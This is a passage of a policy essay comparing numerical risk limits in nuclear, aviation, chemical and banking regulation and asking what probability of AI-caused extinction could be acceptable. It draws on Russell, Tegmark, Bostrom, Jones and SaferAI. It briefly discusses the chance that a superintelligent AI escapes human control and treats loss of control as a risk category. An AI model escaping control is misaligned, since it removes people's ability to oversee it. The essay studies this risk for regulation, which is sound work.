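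Deaths from a reactor accident are hard to predict, even when the accident's likelihood is known. NRC staff therefore mostly use a simpler figure of less than one serious core damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, argued for this figure in 1981, reasoning that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be running. The Commission left the figure out of its 1986 policy, which stated only a broader objective of reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe core damage accident. In 1990 it called the figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

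The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release. The staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the two health objectives, and the Commission let them abandon the work.

None of these figures binds an individual plant. The law requires plants to provide "adequate protection", and the NRC presumes that a plant does so if its owner complies with the ordinary regulations. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It told its staff to use the goals to judge the regulations themselves.

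The goals have the most practical effect when the NRC wants to impose a new safety feature on existing plants, beyond what adequate protection requires. The feature must substantially increase safety, and its benefits must justify its costs. Before comparing costs and benefits, NRC staff estimate how much the feature would reduce the frequency of core damage. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial.

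For new designs, the NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) requires a completed probabilistic assessment, but reviewers give more weight to deterministic analysis and engineering judgement. In the deterministic analysis, for example, the designer must show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a major pipe break even if the worst single failure disabled part of the safety equipment at the same time. Environmental groups criticised a draft of the policy for relying too much on probabilities, and the NRC revised it partly in response.

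### Britain: two limits and a duty between them

British regulators use an upper and a lower risk threshold, and a legal duty applies to risks between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general safety regulator, first set out this scheme for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE treated a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year as the most that is tolerable for workers, because that was about the highest risk any large group of them faced. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 per year, because other people impose that risk on them. HSE considers risks below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable because they add very little to the dangers of everyday life.

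Between the two figures, an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator may stop only when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new safety system would lower the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 1,000 neighbours over 40 years, preventing 0.4 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £0.8 million, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a system that costs £3 million. Under ALARP, the operator may still have to buy it. HSE's rules of thumb allow the cost to exceed the benefit by a factor of about 2 where the public's risk is low and about 10 where it is high. The most the operator would have to spend is therefore between about £1.6 million and £8 million, depending on how much risk the neighbours already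 face.

Acts of Parliament impose the duty without specifying the numbers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, calls the upper figure a Basic Safety Level and the lower one a Basic Safety Objective. ONR applies such pairs to several quantities, including how often faults occur and the doses they cause. Once a plant meets the objective, inspectors spend less effort on checking, but the operator is still legally required to make the plant safer if it can do so at little cost.

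Koessler and colleagues note that critics consider ALARP vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. A government taskforce made a similar complaint in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). It wanted ministers to define a national standard for tolerable risk, so that individual regulators would no longer decide how cautious to be. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government has accepted all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. The lawyer Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the change could affect companies well beyond nuclear power, because the test of gross disproportion is part of general safety law.

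American regulators want to go further, at least on radiation from nuclear plants. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, from its radiation protection rules and rely on fixed dose limits. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would clarify the rules without weakening them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save the industry money. Lyman has a point, because a company that only has to stay below a number has no legal reason to go lower, even when it could do so cheaply.

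### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does not restrict the size of a disaster. Ten thousand people who each face a risk of 1 in a million might die one at a time over many centuries, or all in the same explosion. To address accidents that kill many people at once, regulators of chemical plants and similar sites use an F–N curve, which plots the estimated frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Analysts list the possible accidents with their frequencies and death tolls, then, for each value of N, add up the frequencies of those that would kill at least N people. The regulator then draws a limit line on the same graph.

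The Dutch line passes through one accident in 100,000 years for ten or more deaths, and then falls with the square of the death toll:

F ≤ 10⁻³ ÷ N²

An accident that kills ten times as many people therefore has to be a hundred times rarer. Suppose a plant has two possible accidents, one that would kill 10 people and happens 5 times in a million years, and one that would kill 100 and happens twice in ten million years. The total frequency of accidents that kill ten or more people is 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁵. For a hundred or more deaths it is 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the limit of 10⁻⁷. The larger accident breaks the limit even though it causes fewer deaths on average, 2 per 100,000 years compared with 5 for the smaller one.

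Britain's HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it could happen more than once in 5,000 years, a figure it based on a cluster of refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, near London. The Dutch line is 500 times stricter, allowing such an accident once in 2.5 million years. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because HSE's marks the top of the tolerable range, with ALARP still applying below it, while Dutch authorities used theirs as a guide value and could permit a site that exceeded it if they explained why. Since 2024, Dutch planning law has relied more on mapped zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach people indoors.

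The binding Dutch limit on individual risk bars new homes where an unprotected person who was always present would have more than a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by an industrial accident. The government chose this limit so that industry would add at most 1% to the lowest death rate of any age group, about 1 in 10,000 a year among children aged 10 to 14.

Experts have disagreed widely about whether a large accident deserves extra weight, which is an ethical question. In its 1980 proposal, the NRC's advisory committee raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 100 deaths in one accident would count as about 250. A year later, engineers at General Atomic, a reactor manufacturer, drew two alternative limit lines for the same plants. One allowed an accident with 100 eventual cancer deaths once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the other allowed only 0.1 deaths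 at that frequency. Extending such a line to human extinction would magnify the disagreement, because the resulting limit would depend almost entirely on the slope chosen.

### Cars, Martian soil and banks

Some newer limits deal with problems closer to those of AI, such as software that makes its own decisions, a harm nobody has ever observed, and companies that compete across borders.

The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles (Regulation 2022/1426) give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation in a footnote, based on accident data for cars, buses and lorries. The manufacturer proposes its own acceptance criterion and may use a different measure, provided it shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. Its evidence comes from simulations, track tests, driving on public roads and an audit of its safety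 management. Establishing the rate with 95% confidence from driving alone would require about 30 million hours of operation without a death.

Scientists planning to bring soil back from Mars have no accident data for the harm they are trying to prevent. In 2012, a European Science Foundation panel recommended that a mission should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle above a size threshold of a small fraction of a micrometre. The panel could not calculate the probability that Martian organisms exist and would harm life on Earth, so it set the limit on containment, which engineers can analyse. It chose one in a million because that was a conventional figure for a very small risk, and did not derive it from biology.

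In banking, many countries did agree on one number. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, decided in the 2000s that a large bank using its own risk estimates should hold enough capital to absorb its loan losses in 999 years out of 1,000. The committee remarked that 99.9% might seem rather high, but it chose the figure partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates.

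A bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and how much it would then lose, and puts these estimates into a formula. The 99.9% is already built into the formula, so the bank doesn't have to prove that it will survive 999 years in a thousand. For company loans with a 1% yearly chance of default, the formula uses a default rate of about 14%, to represent a year so bad that it is expected once in a thousand years. Each member of the Committee has to put its agreements into national law because they aren't treaties.

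During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, governments on both sides of the Atlantic had to rescue banks. The crisis wasn't a clear test of the number, because many banks had barely started to use the new formula. But afterwards the Committee did not rely on risk estimates alone. It required banks to hold capital of at least 3% of their total exposure, however safe they thought their loans were. Later it also barred banks from using their own models to reduce their capital requirement below 72.5% of what a standard calculation would give.

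These backstops resemble the rule that no single failure may destroy an aircraft. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries and found that all five combined probability estimates with requirements that apply regardless of the estimate.

### What happens when the estimate is too high

Koessler and colleagues distinguish between two uses of a risk threshold. In direct use, someone compares a risk estimate with the threshold before deciding whether to proceed. In indirect use, a regulator consults the threshold when setting safety rules. They regard direct use as the usual practice and American nuclear regulation as an exception, but the legal consequences of thresholds vary more than this distinction suggests.

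| Limit | Use | If the estimate exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | Direct | The manufacturer has to change the design or find another way to show that it is safe enough |
| Dutch individual risk, 10⁻⁶ a year | Direct | The authority may not allow new homes there |
| British public risk, 10⁻⁴ a year | Direct | The regulator will normally demand a reduction or refuse permission, whatever the cost |
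| Dutch F–N line (before 2024) | Direct, but only as guidance | The authority had to give reasons for allowing the site |
| EU automated driving, 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour | Direct, but optional | The manufacturer may justify a different criterion |
| American nuclear safety goals | Indirect | The individual plant may continue; the NRC may reconsider its rules |
| Basel, 99.9% a year | Indirect | The question doesn't arise, since the bank only applies the formula |

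Regulators can use a numerical limit directly only if they trust the risk estimates enough to refuse a permit because of them. Aviation has such estimates for mechanical and electronic parts because airlines have recorded failures over hundreds of millions of flights. In 1990 the NRC chose indirect use because it thought its estimates were not good enough, even after fifteen years of probabilistic assessments. A regulator of frontier AI has far less data than aviation regulators have or the NRC had then.

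When regulators use a numerical goal indirectly, one bad estimate is less likely to let a dangerous plant through, because the plant must comply with ordinary rules that an inspector can check. But nobody has to show that any particular plant meets the goal. American regulators have been giving risk estimates a larger role. In March 2026 they completed a new licensing framework that lets designers choose how to show that they meet safety standards, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) reports. In July they proposed risk-based alternatives to some older prescriptive requirements, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

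### How accurate the estimates have been

The worst risk estimate on record is probably NASA's for the Space Shuttle. Before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers told him the risk was nearer 1 in 100. The programme flew 135 missions from 1981 to 2011 and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

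Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment answer that the managers based their figure on confidence in the programme, not on such an assessment, and that better evidence was available. A safety officer at the launch range had looked at almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or 1 in 24. After allowing for improvements and extra care, he estimated the risk at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100. NASA later applied the full method to the programme's whole history and concluded that the risk had been about 1 in 10 on the early flights and 1 in 90 on the last ones. This defends the method well but does little to support numerical limits. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would not have stopped the *Challenger* launch, because the people who wanted to launch also controlled the official estimate.

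Reactors provide a harder test, since specialists did use the method. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reviewers found in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Five reactor cores have melted at least partly in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island in March 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. A few smaller accidents damaged early and experimental reactors. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the three best-known accidents work out to about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000.

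That rate is higher than the benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but three accidents are a very small sample. If the benchmark were exactly right, 20,000 reactor-years would bring two accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%, so the record fits the benchmark reasonably well. It fits the *Reactor Safety Study* less well, since the study's estimate puts that chance at about 8%. If the average reactor's risk were only 1 in 100,000, a figure that many operators calculate for their own plants, the chance would be about 0.1%.

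The nuclear industry replies that these plants differ from the ones that failed. No Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design, and owners elsewhere have added equipment and training after each accident. Some of that must be true, but the industry can say the same after any accident, so the historical record can never count against the current estimate. Analysts had also usually assessed each reactor separately, a weakness that became clear at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors.

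An estimate can also go wrong before any probabilities are multiplied, when the manufacturer grades how severe a failure would be. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. The limit of 10⁻⁹ and the ban on catastrophic single failures cover only failures that the manufacturer has graded as catastrophic, so neither applied.

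Many practitioners make the more modest claim that the method is better at comparing designs than at giving a true probability, but even comparisons can mislead. An older Union of Concerned Scientists critique of these studies looked at two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same owner and basic design. In the studies, Watts Bar was 13 times more likely to have an accident, but after some recalculation it was only twice as likely. The group also found that the backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors had been much less reliable in practice than in the assessments.

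The NRC's advisers had conceded much of this in 1987. They wrote that nobody could calculate risk precisely, because the data vary, analysts understand some of the physics poorly and no list of accidents is complete. They still thought that regulators and companies would make more consistent decisions with safety goals and risk assessments than without them. Their best evidence was the weaknesses that analysts had found while assessing risk. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of danger four years before both contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. By 1985, according to the NRC, every assessment of an individual plant had revealed weaknesses specific to that plant, which the owners could usually correct with a minor design change or a new procedure.

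## How high a maximum acceptable probability could be set

The highest acceptable probability of human extinction from AI ranges from less than one in a trillion a year to more than nine in ten, depending on the method. The results differ because people compare AI with different things and disagree about whose lives to count.

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators elsewhere have set limits in three main ways. Some based them on the risks people already accept in daily life, a few weighed costs against benefits, and most copied another industry or country.

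### Stretching the limit for a refinery

Copying is the obvious place to start. Britain's HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.01 deaths a year. If a regulator holds that product constant, a larger accident has to be rarer in exact proportion to its death toll:

F = 0.01 ÷ N

The limit for a million deaths is 10⁻⁸ a year, or one in 100 million. The limit for the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive is about 10⁻¹² a year, or one in a trillion.

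This rule treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as no worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Many regulators consider the single large accident worse, with decent reason. A very large disaster overwhelms hospitals and governments, and after extinction nobody is left to recover. Steeper limits such as the Dutch line reflect this aversion to large accidents and, as TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* points out, favour designs that can't kill many people at once. The table starts from HSE's figure each time and changes only the slope.

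| How the limit falls as deaths (N) rise | A million deaths | Everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N | 10⁻⁸ a year | 10⁻¹² a year |
| With N to the power 1.2, the weight that the NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| With the square of N, as on the Dutch line | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |

The last figure is so small that no engineer could show that any activity meets it. A risk held at that limit for the age of the universe would add up to about one in ten billion.

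The starting point matters as much as the slope. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British authorities set the boundary of unacceptable risk at 1 in 10,000 a year for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set it at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The limits in these two rich countries differ by a factor of 100,000 even before any extrapolation.

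There is also a good case against extending the British figure this far. It comes from Canvey Island, where ministers judged the danger just tolerable after improvements, so it reflects a political decision about one stretch of the Thames. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If it may not suit a dam, it is hard to see how it could settle what risk of extinction is acceptable. HSE didn't enforce it strictly even for chemical plants. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, states a policy of not enforcing risk reductions where the only concern is the number of people who might die in a single accident.

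HSE's limits for individuals allow a much higher probability. If an accident kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. HSE's upper limit for the public would therefore make a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction just tolerable, provided the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. HSE's rules allow either 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹², depending on whether the limit accounts for how many people die at once.

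The limit for AI could instead be based on the risk from natural disasters, which avoids stretching a rule meant for refineries. Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes carry about a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century, or one in a million a year. If AI were allowed to add 0.1% to that risk, as the American nuclear safety goals allow for ordinary risks of death, its limit would be one in a billion a year. But if the background risk also includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics, the limit rises, and humanity's recklessness in one field is used to justify more of it in another.

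### Limits that people have proposed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arrives at a similar figure by comparison with nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

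His starting point is stricter than most nuclear limits. The NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is a thousand times looser. The closest match is probably the British objective of 1 in 10 million a year for accidents that eventually kill 100 people or more. His next step is surprisingly lenient, because he treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, though it would kill tens of millions of times as many people as even a bad one. A 1 in 100 million annual risk of extinction still means 82 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.01 for HSE's refinery.

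Russell also compares his limit with current estimates of the danger, but the gap he reports varies. In the 2025 article he called AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he said in New Delhi a few months later that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Neither multiple follows clearly from the figures around it, partly because a chance of extinction at some unstated time can't be divided by a limit per year. Still, estimates in the tens of percent far exceed his limit on any reading.

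The physicist Max Tegmark took his precedent from the atomic bomb. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, he would have refused to go ahead if the chance had been above roughly three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three MIT students therefore named the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control the "Compton constant".

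The Compton constant is an estimate. Tegmark told the Guardian, as PC Gamer reports, that companies should calculate it and that it isn't enough for them to "feel good about it". He thinks that several companies using one agreed method would create political pressure for safety rules. But somebody would still have to decide what value is low enough, and Compton's example is an unreliable guide. Tegmark's paper calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 in 100,000, while the Guardian article, archived by News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives one in three million. The physicists' own written report gave no such probability and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

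As in a risk budget, even a tiny Compton constant adds up if people run the risk often, so Tegmark's group also wants to know how frequently occasions for losing control arise. Suppose one arises every week for 25 years, or 1,300 in all. If the chance of losing control is 3 in a million each time, the total chance is 0.4%. At 3 in 100,000 it is 3.8%, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 73%. A limit on the constant alone would therefore do very little to control the total risk.

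The same problem undermines the least strict of the explicit limits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that everyone name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses the proposal in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025).

Häggström warns that a company could easily apply such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He doesn't name his own figure, but says it is far below what he sees as the current risk.

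Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rejects any limit as high as Aaronson's. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* quotes her as expecting the world to agree that "it's not worth imposing whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner. That puts the limit below 1%, though she doesn't say how far below. But she is comparing fast development with slower development, while Aaronson is comparing developing advanced AI with never building it and staying exposed to every other threat, some of which AI might prevent.

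### Trading extinction against growth

One way to assess a limit is to calculate the expected number of deaths. Häggström calculates that a model with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average, which is a lot for a single product. The same method makes small safety gains look very valuable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives. But Häggström doesn't treat the 8,000 figure as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large harms. The calculation also leaves out any good the model does.

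Economists include the benefits by asking what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth, which is how *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) frames the question. The best-known model is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can use AI for T years and then switch it off, which ends both the growth and the danger. It chooses T to maximise

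e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, c₀ today's consumption and u the well-being that people get from consuming. The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is how well off the survivors are. The best moment to stop is when

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, a gain of 0.1. It also carries a 1% chance of losing something worth 6, an expected loss of 0.06. The gain is larger, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. When a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, the gain and the expected loss are equal, and society should stop.

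How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so people keep accepting risk to get more. With γ at 2, well-being has a maximum, and with Jones's numbers people today have six sevenths of it. Even infinite wealth would then justify a one-off extinction risk of no more than 14%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ falls to 5, below today's value of life, and society should never switch AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

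Economists often use values of γ around 2 or higher, so the cautious rows are probably closer to how people feel about money. But the model leaves out the option of keeping the technology while making it safer, and it assumes the yearly risk is known. A government would also have to choose γ before it could calculate a limit, and choosing 2 instead of 1 changes the limit by a factor of eight.

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lowers the death rate. Jones considers this case in a fuller version of the model, and a rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose people face a 1% yearly chance of death and discount the future by another 1% a year. Their future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 good years. If AI halves the death rate, their future is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 good years. They should accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange, even if they place no value on extra consumption.

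### Bostrom's case for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise age and die. To him, building superintelligence resembles risky surgery on a patient with a fatal illness. If the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence could keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy might rise to about 1,400 years. The gamble lengthens the average life if

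(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any probability of doom, p, below 97%.

Waiting can still be better than building superintelligence at once. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so many people would die during a delay, but the delay can also make the technology safer. With a 20% risk today and the same life expectancies, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. Bostrom's own models also include discounting, quality of life and other factors. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly to the brink of superintelligence, then pause briefly before full deployment.

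The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only ten years to the average life, the same formula would allow a risk of 20%. The formula also compares building superintelligence with never building it. Someone who thinks careful researchers could build it safely in 30 years faces a different choice, because most people now alive could wait and still benefit. The surgery analogy is also weakened by the fact that surgeons ask the patient first, while here a few people would decide for everybody, including children with 80 years ahead of them and adults who would gladly settle for a normal lifespan.

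Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion when he counted future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He later conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If we use that number instead of today's population, the expected loss from Häggström's one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 lives to ten billion.

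Whether future generations are counted matters more than any refinement of the model, and regulators have not settled the question. HSE found no general agreement on how much weight to give the fear of irreversibly harming future generations. Häggström now considers the question an impractical detour, because the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act. That is an effective reply to someone who wants to ignore the risk, but not to Bostrom's 2026 argument, which is itself about people alive today.

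### What the public would accept

The planner in these models is imaginary, and real people might choose differently. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer people's preferences from the risks they already ran. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Road crashes kill roughly 1 in 8,000 Americans a year. If people regard driving as voluntary and AI as imposed, Starr's ratio suggests a limit of about one in eight million a year for AI.

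But people may live with a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked residents of Eugene, Oregon, whether the risks of 30 activities and technologies were acceptable. The respondents thought many of them were already too risky, so the number of deaths an activity already causes is a poor guide to how much risk people consider acceptable.

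Polls about AI mostly ask what conditions it should meet rather than what probability of harm people would accept. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by Tegmark, published an American survey in October 2025 in which 64% of adults wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none at all. Taken literally, "proven safe" means a limit near zero. But respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for such a low limit, and few people have practice distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million.

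### Whose consent, and whose decision

Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. In medicine each patient can refuse, but giving every person on Earth a veto would stop practically any large project. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. An American election would still leave out about 96% of the people exposed.

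Consent matters less where those who bear a risk also gain from it. Extinction would spread the harm evenly, unlike a refinery accident, which kills people living nearby, but the benefits of AI are spread much less evenly. An investor in an AI company may become very rich while someone who loses her job to that company's model gets little, though both face the same chance of dying. Jones's economic model leaves out this difference because it treats everyone as identical.

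Above its upper limit on risk to life, HSE applies a principle of equity, under which no ordinary benefit justifies exposing someone to the risk. A regulator could treat AI the same way. Bostrom would object that a fixed maximum might condemn people to die of old age. HSE accepts a milder version of his point, noting that electricity kills some people each year but saves many more. They would still disagree about whether saving lives can ever justify exceeding the upper limit. At present, AI's life-saving benefits are far more speculative than electricity's.

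For now, AI companies decide how much risk to accept, and they accept some whenever they release a model, even if they don't state the level. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capabilities instead of probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy a score of 8% for how well it defined the risk it would tolerate. The policy described dangerous abilities but gave no explicit risk tolerance. The assessment recommended stating a maximum in terms of probability and severity.

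Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. Companies profit from a release while most of the harm would fall on others, and a company that chooses its limit after seeing the estimate can always set it high enough to pass. Russell said in The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that governments are neglecting their duty if they let private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". According to NDTV, he has asked governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence and to make developers prove that they meet the safety requirements before release, as aircraft manufacturers must. Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers. This division of labour seems sensible, because choosing a limit requires public authority, while the companies have most of the knowledge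 needed to show that a model meets it.

A limit set by a public authority won't necessarily be strict. HSE observes that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war, and a government that believes it is racing a rival to superintelligence could set a very high limit with the full support of its voters. People in every other country would face the same risk without having had a vote.

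## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

A regulator that has chosen a limit needs a risk estimate to compare with it. Some researchers build a risk model, which divides the progression from hazard to harm into steps and gives each step a probability. Others ask experts or practised forecasters directly how likely the harm is. Testers can also count how often AI systems do things they shouldn't, but those counts cover only the first steps from hazard to harm.

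### An attack on a power grid, step by step

The most detailed method so far comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of deliberate misuse by multiplying four factors: the number of people or groups who might attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It estimates all four first for a world without AI and then for one in which attackers use it. The difference between the two results is the "uplift" from AI.

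Suppose the catastrophe is a cyberattack on a power grid that causes at least $100 billion of damage. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of getting into the company's network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of then causing a long blackout | 5% | 10% |
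| Chance that the blackout costs at least $100 billion | 5% | 5% |

Without AI, the groups make 10 attempts a year and one in a thousand succeeds (20% × 10% × 5%), so a long blackout happens about once a century. One in twenty of those blackouts costs $100 billion or more, so the yearly probability of an attack that costly is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. With AI, the groups make 30 attempts a year and six in a thousand succeed, so a long blackout happens every five or six years. The yearly probability of an attack costing $100 billion or more rises to 0.9%, or about 1 in 110.

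The risk rose eighteenfold even though no single step more than doubled. Someone who tested only whether AI helps people break into networks would have seen the chance of success rise from 20% to 30% and might have considered the increase minor. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about capability scores in general, which they treat as an input to a risk model rather than its result.

The chain also shows where protection would help most. If grid operators isolated their control systems well enough to cut attackers' chance of reaching them from 20% to 2%, the risk would fall by 90%, provided attackers found no way around the isolation.

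Researchers can report the result as expected damage instead. If the average long blackout costs $8 billion, the expected loss is $80 million a year without AI and $1.44 billion with it. Insurers can use this figure, but one catastrophe and many small losses can have the same expected loss, so a regulator who wants to limit catastrophes also needs the probability.

Some dangers have no baseline risk to estimate because they can't occur without AI. One is loss of control, when an AI system escapes human control, and Murray and colleagues accept that their comparison with a baseline works differently for it.

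### How uncertainty in each step widens the result

Because nobody knows these figures exactly, SaferAI asks each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. A computer then picks a random value for each step based on the experts' answers, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called a Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible results.

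Suppose each of the six figures in the AI column has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the 90% range for the final probability runs from about 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 8 a year. If all six figures are too low by a factor of three, the true rate of such attacks is 729 times the estimate.

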